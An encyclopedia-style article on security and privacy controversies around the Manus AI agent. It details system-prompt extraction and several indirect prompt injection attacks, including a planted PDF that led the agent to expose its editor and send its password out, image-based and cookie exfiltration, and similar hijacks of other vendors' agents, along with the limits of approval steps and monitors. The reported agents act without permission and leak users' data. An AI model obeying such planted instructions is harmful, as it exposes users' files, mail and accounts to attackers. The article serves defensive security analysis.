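# Security and privacy controversies around the Manus AI agent

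## What Manus is and how it carries out a task

Manus is an AI agent, a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as browsing or running code, to finish a task. Its maker, Butterfly Effect, began in China, now has its headquarters in Singapore and publishes under the product's name. Unlike a chatbot that only replies with text, Manus can produce a spreadsheet, build a working website or send an email. It does most of this on a computer in the cloud, but since late 2025 it can also work in the user's own browser and, more recently, on the user's own machine. Most complaints about its security and privacy concern what is stored on those computers and who can give the agent instructions.

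Xiao Hong, the chief executive, studied at Huazhong University of Science and Technology and had already built Monica, an AI assistant with more than four million users, according to iChongqing. Ji Yichao, known as Peak, is the chief scientist. His earlier work includes Magi, a large knowledge graph, and Steiner, an open-source model. The third founder, Zhang Tao, came from ByteDance and other Chinese technology firms and is chief product officer, according to Stanford. The three were still together in September 2026, when Xiao posted a photograph of them at the launch of a new app, according to 凤凰网's *Manus创始人肖弘：Manus早于Codex和Claude cowork出现* (2026).

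The company released Manus in March 2025 to people with an invitation code. Its first annual letter, *AI shouldn't just think, it should also do*, dates the launch to 5 March, while ChinaTalk's *Manus* and most other outside accounts give 6 March. The launch video cost the company $24.80, for editing software and music rights. Demand for the codes far exceeded supply, and sellers listed them second-hand for 50,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $7,000 to $14,000), though it is less clear that anyone paid that much. Global Times reported that Zhang attributed the restriction to limited server capacity and asked the public to be patient with a start-up of a few dozen people.

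Early users, who had queued for access, disagreed about how well Manus worked. *China's Manus follows DeepSeek in challenging U.S. AI lead* (Rai, Zhu and Chan, 2025) quoted Ji calling the product "truly autonomous" and a cancer researcher praising its results. It also cited users whose tasks had crashed or come back with factual mistakes, and Yiran Chen, an engineering professor at Duke University, who called it "a half-finished product".

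Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but Beijing ordered Meta to cancel the deal in April 2026. Manus (2026) announced its return to independence that August and resumed independent operations on 1 September.

### One task, from request to result

Kocpc, a Taiwanese technology site, described what the user sees in one of the company's launch examples, in which someone uploads a ZIP file of job applications and asks which candidates are the strongest. Tizkova's *How Manus Uses E2B to Provide Agents With Virtual Computers* gives the fullest account of how the system works. It is a customer case study about E2B, which supplies the software that runs those computers, so its praise counts for little. Its technical outline is more useful, and it agrees with what Yong Qian, an early user, told Rai and colleagues, which is that Manus writes a task list, works through it one step at a time,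 fixes problems as they come up and asks when it needs new instructions.

A developer gives the model standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's first message. A system prompt might tell the model to deliver every long report as a file. Users obtained Manus's system prompt within days of the launch.

The uploaded ZIP goes into a sandbox, the isolated cloud computer that Manus assigns to a task. If the user starts a second task to plan a holiday, that task gets a separate sandbox that doesn't contain the applications. The written request goes to a planner agent, which breaks it into subtasks before the sandbox does anything with the file. Here the subtasks might be to open the archive, read each application, compare the applicants and write up a ranking.

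The executor agent, which talks to the user and operates the tools, then takes over from the parts of Manus that handle planning and knowledge. It works in a loop in which the model picks an action, the sandbox performs it, and the model checks the result before picking the next one. Zhang told Tizkova that the agent had 27 tools. They include tools for opening web pages in a browser, running commands in a terminal, and creating, editing or deleting files. For the first subtask, the model would choose a terminal command to unpack the archive. The sandbox would run it, saving the individual résumés to its disk alongside the original ZIP.

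Software in the sandbox can extract the text of a PDF résumé, but only the model can assess whether six years in a bank's fraud team suits the vacancy, so the text has to go from the sandbox to the model. The model runs outside the sandbox, and Butterfly Effect built Manus on models from other companies. According to Kocpc, the agent goes through the material page by page and records the important information. Any notes it writes to disk are also stored in the sandbox.

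The model then chooses scoring criteria, lists each applicant's strengths, ranks the applicants and tells the user which criteria it applied. A recruiter can tell Manus that one skill matters more than another. According to *Introducing Manus* (2025), a launch-week blog post by the software vendor WorkOS, Manus then stores that preference and adjusts its recommendations. The model may also write a short program to help with sorting or tabulating, which the sandbox runs and keeps as a working file. The scores still come from the model's judgment, and sorting them with code does not show that they are right.

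The first answer in the demonstration is a set of bullet points. The user can ask for a table instead, in which case the model chooses the columns and the sandbox writes the spreadsheet. Manus calls this file an artifact, a finished product that the user can download from the conversation. Learn Prompting, a training site, accurately summarizes the whole job as four operations (extract, assess, rank, format) but doesn't say where each one happens.

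The user can switch off their own computer while the task runs. They can also watch the agent's steps live in a side panel labelled "Manus's computer", and WorkOS noted that they can replay a finished session. Replays require the company to store a record of the task's steps as well as its output. The agent can pause the sandbox to ask the user for credentials when a website requires a login, or for help when a site requires proof that the visitor is human.

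In the reading step, most of the text the model takes in was written by the applicants, not by the recruiter who gave the order. This makes the agent vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, an attack in which the agent obeys text planted in a page, file or email as if the user had written it. For instance, an applicant could add a line in white type on a white background telling the agent to rank him first. The recruiter would never see it, but the text-extraction software would pass it to the model with everything else.

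### What a sandbox holds and how long it lasts

According to a description Manus published in January 2026, the sandbox is a complete virtual machine with a network connection, a file system, a browser and the usual software tools. It stores the user's attachments, the files the agent makes, and any configuration the task needs, including access tokens, which are strings of characters that a service accepts in place of a password. The user uploads some of these tokens, and Manus assigns others to the user so that the agent can call outside software. By the end of the hiring task, the sandbox would contain the ZIP, the unpacked résumés, any notes and scripts, the finished ranking, and any tokens the job required.

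Both the user and the agent have full control of this machine, including root access, the highest level of permission on a computer. Either can change system files or format the whole disk. The company defends this on the grounds that nothing done inside one sandbox affects another or the Manus service, that the user's account data can't be reached from the sandbox, and that Manus creates a new machine if the old one breaks beyond repair. This isolation is a sensible way to protect the service and other customers, but it does less to protect the user's files in the sandbox, because anyone who manages to steer the agent gets the same full control over them.

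Manus creates a sandbox when a new session needs one. The sandbox goes to sleep when idle and wakes when the user returns, with its files unchanged. Manus may recycle it after 7 days of sleep for free users and 21 days for Pro subscribers. Those figures were still on the company's site in August 2026. Tizkova's older figure was 14 days for paying users.

Recycling removes the machine, but most of the important files survive. When the user reopens the task, Manus builds a new sandbox and restores the uploaded attachments, the artifacts, and project files such as slides and websites. Only intermediate code and temporary files are permanently lost. To restore an upload after destroying the machine that held it, the company must have a copy somewhere else, and its description sets no time limit on those copies. The 7- and 21-day periods therefore apply only to the sandbox, not to how long Manus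 keeps uploads such as the applicants' résumés.

A user can share a task or invite collaborators to it. Someone who receives a shared task sees only the conversation and the finished products. A collaborator can instruct the agent, and through it can read or change anything in the sandbox. Manus warns that this may leak data, and it advises users with sensitive material in a task to start a new one and copy over only what the collaborator needs.

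### How the agent's reach grew

The hiring task stays inside one disposable machine, but many features Butterfly Effect has added since let the agent act outside it.

A connector lets Manus act in another service, such as Gmail or Google Drive, with the user's authorization. With the Gmail connector on, for example, the agent can send a message from the user's own address. According to its posts, the company added connectors for Google Drive and Slack in December 2025, Instagram in March 2026 and Zoom in June. Manus says it uses only the connectors a user has authorized, and it turns them off automatically when a collaborator joins a task.

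Manus announced a browser extension called Browser Operator on 18 November 2025 and opened it to all users four days later. Until then the agent had browsed from the cloud, where websites didn't recognize it and often asked it to log in or prove it was human. The extension lets it work in the user's own browser, where sites such as a customer database or a paid news archive recognize the device and the user is already logged in. Manus states in its documentation that it neither stores nor transmits the user's credentials, but an agent inside an open session doesn't need the password. The user clicks "Authorize" once for each task, and that click covers everything the agent does in the browser during the task. The agent works in a dedicated tab that the user can watch, take over or close.

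On 16 March 2026, Manus extended the agent to the user's own computer. The company's *Introducing My Computer* describes a desktop application for macOS and Windows that lets the agent run terminal commands, edit local files and control local programs. In one example, a florist asks Manus to sort thousands of photographs into folders. In another, a user who is out without a laptop asks Manus to find a contract on their home computer and email it to a client through Gmail, a task that uses both the new feature and a connector.

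My Computer asks for permission more often than Browser Operator does. The user first picks the folders the agent may work with, then must approve each terminal command before it runs. "Allow Once" keeps this approval step for later commands, while "Always Allow", which Manus recommends for trusted tasks, removes it to save time.

On 30 April 2026, Manus added a permanent counterpart to the sandbox. Manus' *Introducing Cloud Computer* describes it as a rented machine that never switches off, meant for jobs such as running a customer-service bot or maintaining a database that grows every week. Ordinary tasks cannot access one another's files, but all tasks on the same Cloud Computer share one disk, so the agent can still open a file saved there last month. Each task still starts in a temporary sandbox, and Manus decides case by case whether to use the permanent machine. When the customer stops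 paying, the company closes the machine and deletes its working files, but finished reports and spreadsheets stay in the chat history.

Manus 2.0 came out on 28 September 2026. Releasebot's *Manus Release Notes* (2026), a feed of the company's announcements, reproduces the full announcement. Scheduled tasks used to start only at a fixed time, but with the new Automations feature, an incoming email, a Slack message or a calendar event can also start one. The user still writes the rule in advance, but a stranger can now trigger the work by sending an email. The new Computer Use feature lets the agent operate approved applications on the user's machine in its own visible workspace, whereas My Computer had worked through typed commands.

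The same release introduced Cue, a separate app for personal agents. Each agent in Cue has its own email address, phone number, wallet and computer. It can send messages, answer the user's calls and leave a summary, and several agents can share a group chat and pass work between them. *Manus 2.0 and Cue give AI agents their own email, phone* (Constantin, 2026) described one of the company's everyday examples, in which the user scans a restaurant's QR code and the agent orders the meal or holds a place in line. The user sets the wallet's spending limit beforehand. In the post that 凤凰网 reported, Xiao suggested that something with its own phone number, email, means of payment, computer and enough intelligence could perhaps count as a person. At launch Cue was in early access and required an invitation code, as Manus had in March 2025, and the company was preparing a version for China.

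## What users extracted in March 2025 and how the company replied

Within five days of the launch, an X user called Jian asked Manus for the sandbox's runtime code and received it. This software carries out the agent's commands on the cloud computer. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI agent Manus uses Claude Sonnet and open-source technology* (2025), he found that the agent appeared to run on Claude Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic. It had 29 tools and used Browser Use, an open-source program that lets a model operate a web browser. The agent's instructions and tool list were posted on the code-sharing site GitHub under the account name jlia0, and other users have copied them more than 2,000 times.

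### The published files

According to the system prompt, in each round of the executor agent's loop the model reads a running log of the user's messages, its own actions and their results, and may then call only one tool.

Three other modules add entries to the same log. The planner supplies numbered steps and updates them with the current step, its status and a short reflection. The executor turns these steps into a more detailed checklist in a file called todo.md and ticks items off as it goes. The knowledge module supplies advice on particular kinds of task, with conditions for when each piece applies. The data-source module supplies documentation for outside data services, such as weather services, that the agent can call from Python. The company pays for those calls, and the user needs no login. The agent is supposed to prefer these services to web search, and web search to the model's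 internal knowledge.

Of the 29 tools, twelve operate the browser, five handle files and five run the terminal. Two send messages to the user, and two put a website or program online. Of the last three, one searches the web, one makes a "Manus Page" and one tells the system that the agent has finished. Two months later Zhang gave a figure of 27, which is close enough to suggest that the list was real and had changed a little.

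In the sandbox, the agent has an ordinary Linux account with "sudo" privileges, so it can run any command as the administrator. To avoid interruptions, the prompt also instructs the agent to use command options that automatically answer confirmation requests and to ask only essential questions, because a question halts the task until the user replies. For sensitive steps in the browser, the agent should suggest that the user take over.

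The prompt also forbids the agent from telling users the names of its tools. Jian's list shows that this rule gave little protection; it is only an instruction, which the model can fail to follow.

One long passage in the published text reads like something the model wrote when someone asked it to describe itself, rather than like instructions, and it deserves much less weight than the rest. Written in the first person, it covers Manus's "personality traits", the programming languages it knows and how to write a good prompt. It also says that Manus cannot share its system prompts, although it was published alongside the system prompt. The line "I learn from interactions and feedback" would be alarming if it meant that Butterfly Effect trained models on customers' tasks, but chatbots often produce sentences like that whether or not they are true, and the company denies training on user data.

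### Ji's reply

Ji, the chief scientist, responded on X on 10 March. According to The Decoder, he confirmed the basic design and did not dispute that Jian had obtained the code. He said the company had only lightly obfuscated the code (scrambled it to make it harder to read) and that the code's sole purpose was to receive commands from the agents.

He then explained that users communicate only with the executor agent, which has no access to the details of the planner, the knowledge agent or the other components. This limits how much text each model has to process. He said it also means that people who jailbreak Manus (trick it into breaking its rules) usually get hallucinated prompts, because the executor generates details it has no access to.

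Ji also said that Manus was using the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, further trained for particular jobs. The team was testing the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He added that Manus would not exist without open-source software and that the company would soon release "quite a few good things" of its own.

Jian's files mostly fit Ji's description, although the remark about hallucination could be read as a denial of them. They describe the kinds of entries the executor should expect from the planner and the knowledge module, but don't contain those modules' own instructions, as one would expect if the executor can't see those instructions. So Jian seems to have obtained the instructions for one part of Manus. Claims to have extracted the planner's prompt through the chat window deserve some doubt.

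Other evidence suggests that the main prompt was genuine. In *The Chinese AI agent Manus brings web search, Ubuntu sandbox*, a hands-on test for the German technology publisher heise, Berlich asked Manus about itself. It listed planner, knowledge and data-source modules, the same three as in Jian's files. It also gave the sandbox's operating system as Ubuntu 22.04, the Linux version named in the prompt. Manus can search the web, so it might have been repeating what Jian had published. But Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, later used one of the listed tools in an attack, which he could not have done if the model had made that tool up.

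Berlich also found some internal text by accident. When Manus stopped halfway through a programming job, the unfinished file contained a note, evidently meant for the model, that only part of the file was being shown "to save on context". Berlich blamed overloaded servers for the failure. The note is consistent with Ji's remark that the system was designed to limit how much text each model handles.

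Ji's promise about open source is harder to check. Berlich noted that the company had also promised in its launch video to release some of the models by the end of 2025, especially those it had trained further for Manus. When Rai and colleagues reported on the product on 11 March, the company had not released any code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or published a detailed technical paper. It is unclear whether it released any of the promised models later.

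### Three different things called a leak

ChinaTalk argued that because Manus "appears to disclose more than it should", it might have broader security weaknesses. Whether it does depends on what Jian accessed. People used "leak" to describe reading the agent's instructions, exploring one's own sandbox, and reaching other customers' data or the company's servers, though these carry very different risks.

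Reading the instructions does the least direct harm. The company has to give them to the model that talks to the user, so it should assume that determined users will eventually see them and should keep secrets such as passwords out of them. The published prompt contains no secrets of this kind, but it could still help an attacker by revealing the tools' names and what each one can do. The leak also shows that the agent will break at least one of its rules for a user who asks in the right way. This is the best argument for ChinaTalk's suspicion, because the advice to hand sensitive steps to the user is also just a sentence in the prompt.

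Jian's access to the runtime code was a case of a user looking around their own sandbox. In January 2026, Manus said that it deliberately gives users full control over the sandbox, and compared the machine to one bought from a cloud provider. Manus may have adopted this policy after the embarrassment, so a statement made ten months later doesn't prove that this was always the plan. But the March 2025 prompt already gave the agent administrator rights, and Berlich could view the code through a version of the editor Visual Studio Code that Manus opened for him in the browser. It would have been strange for Manus to offer this access while trying to keep the contents of the disk secret from the user.

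Manus calls its approach "Zero Trust", which in computer security usually means checking every request, wherever it comes from. Under this approach, the company's servers should treat a sandbox as if an attacker might already control it. If they do, a user who reads the code inside gains very little. Tizkova reported that the sandboxes run on Firecracker, a lightweight virtual machine developed by Amazon's cloud division. Each virtual machine has its own operating system, so an administrator inside one has no special rights on the physical computer or the other virtual machines on it.

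Ji's account is weaker on access tokens. He described the code as a mere receiver of commands, but a user with root access can presumably also read any tokens in the sandbox, including those that Manus issues. How serious this is depends on what each token permits and how soon it expires, and the company's description covers neither. The risk is small if a token works for one user's task for an hour, but it would be bigger if a token opened a data service on the company's own account. Nothing Jian published shows that a token with that access existed.

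His files also do not contain other customers' data or show that he had entered the company's servers. The closest thing to access across sandboxes occurred in Berlich's test. Manus sometimes stopped after complex questions and told him that he had exceeded the context size, so he had to continue in a new task. The agent in the new task could open and work on data from the earlier, stopped sandbox. Both tasks belonged to his account, so he saw nobody else's files, and he treated this access as a convenience.

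Berlich didn't explain how the data moved from one sandbox to the other. The service may have copied it, much as it restores files after recycling a sandbox, or the new sandbox may have had access to the old one's disk. Manus promises that operations inside a sandbox affect only that sandbox. Reading another sandbox's files arguably doesn't break that promise, since it changes nothing. It is harder to reconcile with the company's assurance that session and account data can't be reached from the sandbox, unless "session data" excludes task files.

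Manus advises users to start a new task before inviting a collaborator. If the agent could still fetch files from an old task, this would protect users much less than it seems to, because the collaborator could ask for those files. Berlich tested an early version in 2025 and the advice dates from 2026, so the company may have blocked this access in between. Users could easily check with two tasks and a harmless file.

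### The "wrapper" dispute and the suppliers

Ji's list of models also contributed to an argument over whether Manus was a "wrapper", a product that puts an attractive interface on another company's model. Rai and colleagues found it unclear how far Manus went beyond refining Claude and Qwen, but it relied heavily on both. Two people with direct knowledge told The Information that Manus paid Anthropic an average of $2 per task while it was not yet charging users.

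None of the coverage by The Decoder, ChinaTalk or Rai and colleagues quotes Xiao, the chief executive, on the extraction. He had defended wrappers before the launch, in a January 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated. He described Poe, a fast-growing app of 2023, as "essentially a shell around a big model" and recalled telling investors that perfecting the shell would still be "a big deal". His earlier product, Monica, had followed the same plan by bringing all the major models into one place.

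The best evidence for his view is that Manus could do things that rival agents could not. In ChinaTalk's *Manus a DeepSeek moment*, the AI policy writer Dean Ball said he usually tests agents by having them book a train ticket on Amtrak's website. OpenAI's agent, Operator, consistently failed, while Manus succeeded on its first attempt. That was one booking on a borrowed account, but it suggests that the planning and tools added something. The company's own evidence was a chart of record scores on GAIA, a test of practical tasks for AI agents. The Decoder pointed out that the chart's axis started at 30% instead of zero, which exaggerated Manus's lead, and that the company had revealed too little for outsiders to check the scores.

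Jian's files support both camps to some extent. They show real engineering in the log, the checklist and the division of labour between modules, but they also suggest that others could build something similar fairly quickly. In the comments under the files, one developer advertised a rival agent with "every tool that manus has" and said he had built its core in three days. He was promoting his own product, and the same tools don't guarantee the same results, but the prompt and tool list were clearly not much of a barrier to competitors. "Wrapper" seems a fair description of where the intelligence came from, but not if it means that the team had built nothing.

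People also disagreed about how candid the company had been. An article on the Chinese portal NetEase described the team as upfront about using outside models and comfortable with the "shell" label. The launch video mentioned "several distinct models", and Ji thanked the open-source community in a demo video, according to The Wire China. But on 9 March The Decoder reported that the team still hadn't said which models it used. Ji named them only after Jian had published his findings, so Jian deserves some of the credit for the company's openness.

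Which company's model Manus used matters for privacy as well as originality. When a recruiter gave Manus a folder of job applications in March 2025, the applicants' details could go to Anthropic, though neither the recruiter nor the applicants had any reason to think it was involved. An employer that allows staff to send personal data only to approved suppliers can't enforce that rule if it doesn't know which suppliers receive the data.

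For a customer worried about data going to China, where Manus's Qwen models ran mattered more than who developed them. Anthropic controls access to Claude, so that model's name is a good indication of who supplies the service. But Alibaba publishes many Qwen models for anyone to download, and Butterfly Effect could have run its versions on its own servers or on rented ones in any of several countries. The Decoder's account of Ji's reply does not include where they ran. On 11 March, the day after the reply, the company announced a partnership with Alibaba's Qwen team. TechNode's *Manus partners with Alibaba's Qwen to expand AI capabilities* (2025) described the aim as making all of Manus's functions available on Chinese models and computing platforms.

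Users were soon guessing again about which models Manus used. The blog post *Manus Experience* (2025) noted that none of the product's three modes was labeled with its model. In late June, members of the Manus group on Discord thought the agent was using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the chat mode was using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. By mid-July, the blogger couldn't tell whether the agent had switched to Claude 4.

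The company has since published a Transparency Hub, where it names its model providers as "Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, etc." and promises not to train models on users' data. Naming providers is an improvement on "several distinct models", but the passage doesn't mention Qwen, and "etc." may cover other suppliers. A recruiter who reads it still can't tell which companies will receive applicants' résumés.

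## How outsiders can take over the agent and what it can then reach

Jian obtained the agent's instructions by asking for them in his own chat window. To control somebody else's agent, an outsider usually has to use indirect prompt injection, which means planting text where the agent will read it. This works because the model receives the recruiter's request and the applicants' résumés as one text and can't reliably distinguish instructions from other content.

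The damage depends on what else the agent can do. Security researchers use the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that reads untrusted text, has access to private data and can send data out, all in the same session. *Manus Agent Security Risks*, a product profile by Adversa AI, which sells security for AI agents, concludes that Manus meets all three conditions by default. In the hiring task, the résumés are the untrusted text. The private data is everything else in the sandbox, plus the recruiter's mailbox if the Gmail connector is on. To send data out, the agent only has to open a web page, because a page's address can carry information to whoever runs the site.

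Isolating the sandbox doesn't prevent this attack. It succeeds if a hidden line in a résumé gets the agent to read files it is already allowed to read and send them over the network connection the sandbox has for ordinary web research. None of that requires access to other customers' machines or the company's servers. Isolation also doesn't protect the recruiter's mailbox, which was never in the sandbox.

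### Rehberger's planted document

Johann Rehberger demonstrated a complete attack in 2025 and described it in *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* on his blog, Embrace The Red. Like Jian, he first extracted the system prompt, where he noticed a tool that can make a program on the sandbox reachable from the internet. The sandbox also had a browser version of Visual Studio Code (the editor Manus had opened for Berlich) and a file containing its password.

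Rehberger put instructions at the end of a PDF and had Manus summarize the document. Without asking the user for permission, Manus opened the editor to the internet, looked up the password, and then visited a web server that Rehberger controlled, passing along the editor's address and the password. He used them to log in, which gave him full control of the sandbox, including its computing power and any documents, code or secrets stored there.

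Rehberger found a second way to get data out. Manus displayed images from any website in its replies, and loading an image sends a request to the site that hosts it. An attacker can put stolen text into that request. In his test, the request carried the user's first message to an outside server.

Rehberger played both attacker and victim, so his demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how often it would. Injection attacks often fail. Adversa AI tried one on xAI's chatbot Grok 20 times in the summer of 2026 and reported a 40% success rate, according to *Prompt Injection*, The Hacker News' running list of stories on the subject. Even a modest success rate is enough for an attacker who can send the same document to thousands of people.

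Rehberger reported the flaws to Manus on 1 June 2025 through the ordinary support address, the only channel he could find. He exchanged messages with the company and sent it a draft of his post about a month before publishing. When the post came out, he still didn't know whether the company would fix anything.

His proposed fixes were mostly routine. He suggested letting customers control which sites Manus can contact and requiring a person's approval before the agent opens the machine to the internet. He thought the most obvious practical defense was to accept connections to an opened machine only from addresses approved in advance. He also wanted Manus to block images from untrusted sites, get better at detecting injected instructions, and warn users about the worst that could happen. Of these fixes, only better detection requires a model that can recognize injected instructions.

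It is unclear whether Butterfly Effect made any of these changes. Adversa AI lists the missing approval step as a current weakness, but its evidence is Rehberger's post, not a new test.

### SilentBridge

Adversa AI also summarizes three attacks called SilentBridge, which it credits to Aura Labs, the research team of the security company Aurascape. All three are "zero-click" attacks, meaning that the victim does nothing outside their normal work, as Adversa AI's *Top 10 zero-click attacks against AI agents* explains. For example, a recruiter could be attacked after asking Manus to research a candidate online.

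According to Adversa AI, the attacks gave outsiders root access to the sandbox and let them take data from Gmail. Root access adds fairly little, since Manus already gives the agent administrator rights. The Gmail theft is more serious because a mailbox can hold years of correspondence unrelated to the task. Each attack had a severity rating of 9.8 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard scale for software flaws. The rating reflects how easily someone could exploit a flaw and how bad the result would be, so it isn't evidence that anyone used these attacks on real customers.

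Adversa AI's summary gives neither the date of the research nor the company's response. It calls the target "Meta Manus", which suggests the work dates from Meta's ownership. SilentBridge deserves less weight than Rehberger's attack, which he documented with screenshots at each stage. Still, Aura Labs has a record of finding real flaws. In August 2025, Aurascape announced that the team had found a way to manipulate the temporary cloud computer behind ChatGPT's agent mode, and that OpenAI had fixed it.

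The most worrying claim appears in one line of Adversa AI's references. The line describes an analysis of SilentBridge by another firm, DeepInspect, and mentions a "cross-tenant" flaw in the network that delivers files. Such a flaw typically lets one customer fetch another customer's file by changing an identifier in a request. Sandbox isolation wouldn't prevent that, because the file would already be outside the sandbox. If the claim is right, the flaw is much more serious than a user exploring their own machine, but one line isn't enough to judge the claim.

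### What Browser Operator could do

A hijacked cloud agent can reach the sandbox and any connectors that are switched on. The Browser Operator extension could also give it access to every account the user is logged in to. Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI systems, examined the extension about a week after its release, when the Chrome Web Store showed more than 40,000 users. Its analysis, *Manus Rubra* (2025), was hurried, and the firm acknowledged skipping its usual slow review because the findings worried it.

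The extension asks for permission to work on every website, read cookies, and use Chrome's debugger, a developer tool that can operate a page as if the user were clicking and typing. It keeps a connection open to Manus's servers, receives commands from them, and sends back page text and screenshots. An automated scanner gave the extension a risk score of 100 out of 100 because of the permissions it requests, though an agent that operates websites for people needs unusually broad permissions.

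Mindgard's cookie test is better evidence. Websites use cookies to remember that someone has logged in, so a stolen cookie can let a thief into an account without the password. The researchers used Manus's own web app to read cookies belonging to arbitrary websites, copy them to a temporary Manus server and upload them to an outside address. Manus says it neither stores nor transmits users' credentials. That may be true of passwords and of normal use, but the test shows that the extension could transmit cookies, which are nearly as useful to a thief.

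The researchers gave those orders themselves. Mindgard reported no case of Manus or an outsider stealing a user's cookies, and it didn't test whether a planted document could trigger the theft. It argued that a malicious email could, which seems plausible given Rehberger's demonstration. It also compared the extension to malware, but conceded that the main difference is the vendor's intent and branding. Intent matters a great deal to whether Manus spies on its users, but much less to what an attacker could do after taking over the agent.

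Mindgard also criticized the extension's one-time authorization, which lasts for the whole conversation. The authorization prompt doesn't list the websites the agent will visit or what it will do there, and the user can't limit either. Chrome displays a notice that something is debugging the tab, but few people would realize this means an agent can read and operate the page.

In response to such concerns, Manus says on the extension's Chrome Web Store page that the user authorizes each session, that the agent works only in the assigned tab, and that closing the tab stops it instantly. By April 2026 the page showed 300,000 users and a newer version than the one Mindgard had tested. The agent normally works only in the assigned tab, but the cookie test got past that limit, at least in the older version. Closing the tab helps only if the user is watching and reacts before the data is taken.

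### Approval steps and spending limits

The system prompt's advice to hand sensitive browser steps to the user is weak protection because planted text can contradict it. With an approval step, the software refuses to carry out the action until the user agrees, whatever the model has decided. In Rehberger's attack, this step would have shown the user a request to open the machine to the internet while Manus was summarizing a PDF, which many people would have found suspicious.

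When My Computer launched in March 2026, users had to approve every terminal command unless they chose "Always Allow". Manus described the user as the commander and the agent as the executor, and promised, "That relationship will never change." By May, Manus' help page *What is the "My Computer" feature capable of?* described a looser rule, under which the agent ran commands automatically in a folder once the user had authorized it, and asked only about sensitive commands.

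Since version 2.0, Manus has offered three permission modes for work on the user's computer. "Ask for approval" requires the user's agreement before every local action. "Approve for me", the default, uses an automatic review that approves safe actions, blocks high-risk ones such as sending private keys to the internet, and leaves some decisions to the user. If the review can't finish, the action doesn't run. "Full access" lets Manus act without asking, though the user sees a warning before switching to it.

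The default is a reasonable compromise, since people who have to approve hundreds of commands soon stop reading them. How well it protects users depends on the automatic review, and Manus doesn't explain how that works. If a language model does the reviewing, planted text might fool it too.

In the two stricter modes, commands need approval to use the network or alter files outside the chosen folder, but they can still read any file that the user's account can open. Whatever the agent reads becomes part of the task, which the model plans in the cloud. The modes cover actions on the user's computer, but it is unclear from the documentation whether they also cover an email sent from the cloud through the Gmail connector. If they don't, a planted instruction might get the agent to read a tax return and email it to a stranger without approval, which would be worth testing. Manus advises people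 to keep secrets out of the agent's reach and to choose "Ask for approval" on computers with sensitive data.

Computer Use, the feature that operates desktop applications, prompts the user for permission before first using each one. If the user chooses "Always allow", the permission applies to every agent on that computer. Someone who approves an email program this way for one harmless task has also approved it for later tasks that involve untrusted documents.

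Cue's main protection for money is the user-set budget that Constantin described. It is unclear whether agents must also ask before each payment. If the software enforces the budget, it limits how much a hijacked agent can spend, but it doesn't stop a bad purchase below the limit or protect the user's messages.

Such purchases are a realistic worry. According to The Hacker News, researchers from Seoul National University, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Largosoft described an attack in July 2026 in which one planted product review can make an agent click "Buy Now" when the user only asked for a summary of the reviews. Cue didn't exist yet, so this is evidence about shopping agents in general.

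Approval steps can fail as well. The Hacker News also reported that hidden text on a web page could make Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, rewrite its own configuration and run an attacker's code without giving the developer a choice. Amazon has since fixed this. Adversa AI advises companies to stop counting approval dialogs as controls. That goes too far for Manus, where asking the user before opening the machine to the internet would have made Rehberger's attack much easier to notice. The Kiro flaw is still a good reason not to rely on approval dialogs alone.

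### The company's defense and Adversa's scores

Besides isolation, Manus can point to outside audits. Adversa AI lists SOC 2 Type 1 and Type 2 reports and certificates for ISO 27001 and ISO 27701. SOC 2 auditors examine a company's security controls, and for a Type 2 report they check that the controls worked over several months. The ISO standards cover the management of information security and privacy. These audits are useful evidence about things like staff access to customer data, but they don't normally test whether an agent will follow a planted instruction.

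Manus also emphasizes that users can stop a task, deny a request or disconnect a folder. These controls help people who watch the agent work, but are less useful to those who leave it running with their computer off. Business customers can send activity records to their own monitoring systems, which would help them investigate an attack but might not let them stop it in time.

Adversa AI gave these defenses 2 points out of 15. It scored Manus 7.36 out of 10 for attack surface (the ways an attacker could get in) and 8.5 out of 10 for blast radius (what an attacker could then reach). Higher is worse on both scales. The combined score of 4.88 is labeled "High" at the top of the profile and "low" further down, so it is hard to interpret.

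Adversa AI reached these figures by rating ten kinds of entry point, six kinds of damage and five kinds of defense, using Manus's documented default settings and other researchers' findings. Manus got one point each for isolation and monitoring, and none for filtering incoming text, requiring approval for actions or screening what the agent sends out. The profile is undated and still describes Manus as part of Meta, so the scores may not reflect the permission modes in version 2.0.

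Some details also look careless. Several entry points score 5 on a scale that ends at 4. Adversa AI recommends adding Firecracker-style isolation, although Tizkova had reported that Manus's sandboxes already run on Firecracker. The scores are best read as a summary of published concerns, and they aren't precise enough to justify two decimal places.

Adversa AI, Aurascape and Mindgard sell security products or services, so they benefit when customers worry about agents. This is a good reason to discount their scores and their comparisons with malware. It matters less for claims that others can check, such as the list of permissions Browser Operator requests.

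### Other companies' agents

Adversa AI also scored 100 agents already in commercial use and reported that 98% of them combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to act on the outside world. The company has the same commercial interest in this figure, but flaws in rival products support the general point.

Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can act on web pages. The security firm Trail of Bits described in *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) how text planted on web pages led the assistant to hand over data from Gmail. In one version of the attack, the page was disguised as a safety check, and the assistant submitted the data to it.

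Anthropic's Claude for Chrome is a browser extension, like Browser Operator. In July 2026, The Hacker News reported a finding by Manifold Security that a malicious extension could make Claude start tasks that read the user's Gmail. In the default mode, the user had to click an approval box first, but in "Act without asking" mode the task ran immediately. This attack is harder to set up than Rehberger's because the victim must already have the malicious extension. Adversa AI described a different attack on Claude's extension, shown at the Black Hat security conference, that worked even in the mode that asks first.

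The closest comparison is Muse, the personal agent Meta launched in September 2026, which also gives each user a separate cloud computer. Meta designed Muse assuming that an attacker might take over the agent. A monitoring layer called Sentinel was supposed to check everything the agent sent out, and the agent was not supposed to have access to the passwords and tokens for connected accounts. According to The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026), the security firm NebuSec showed that one malicious page could still extract a user's private conversations and stored memories without an approval prompt.

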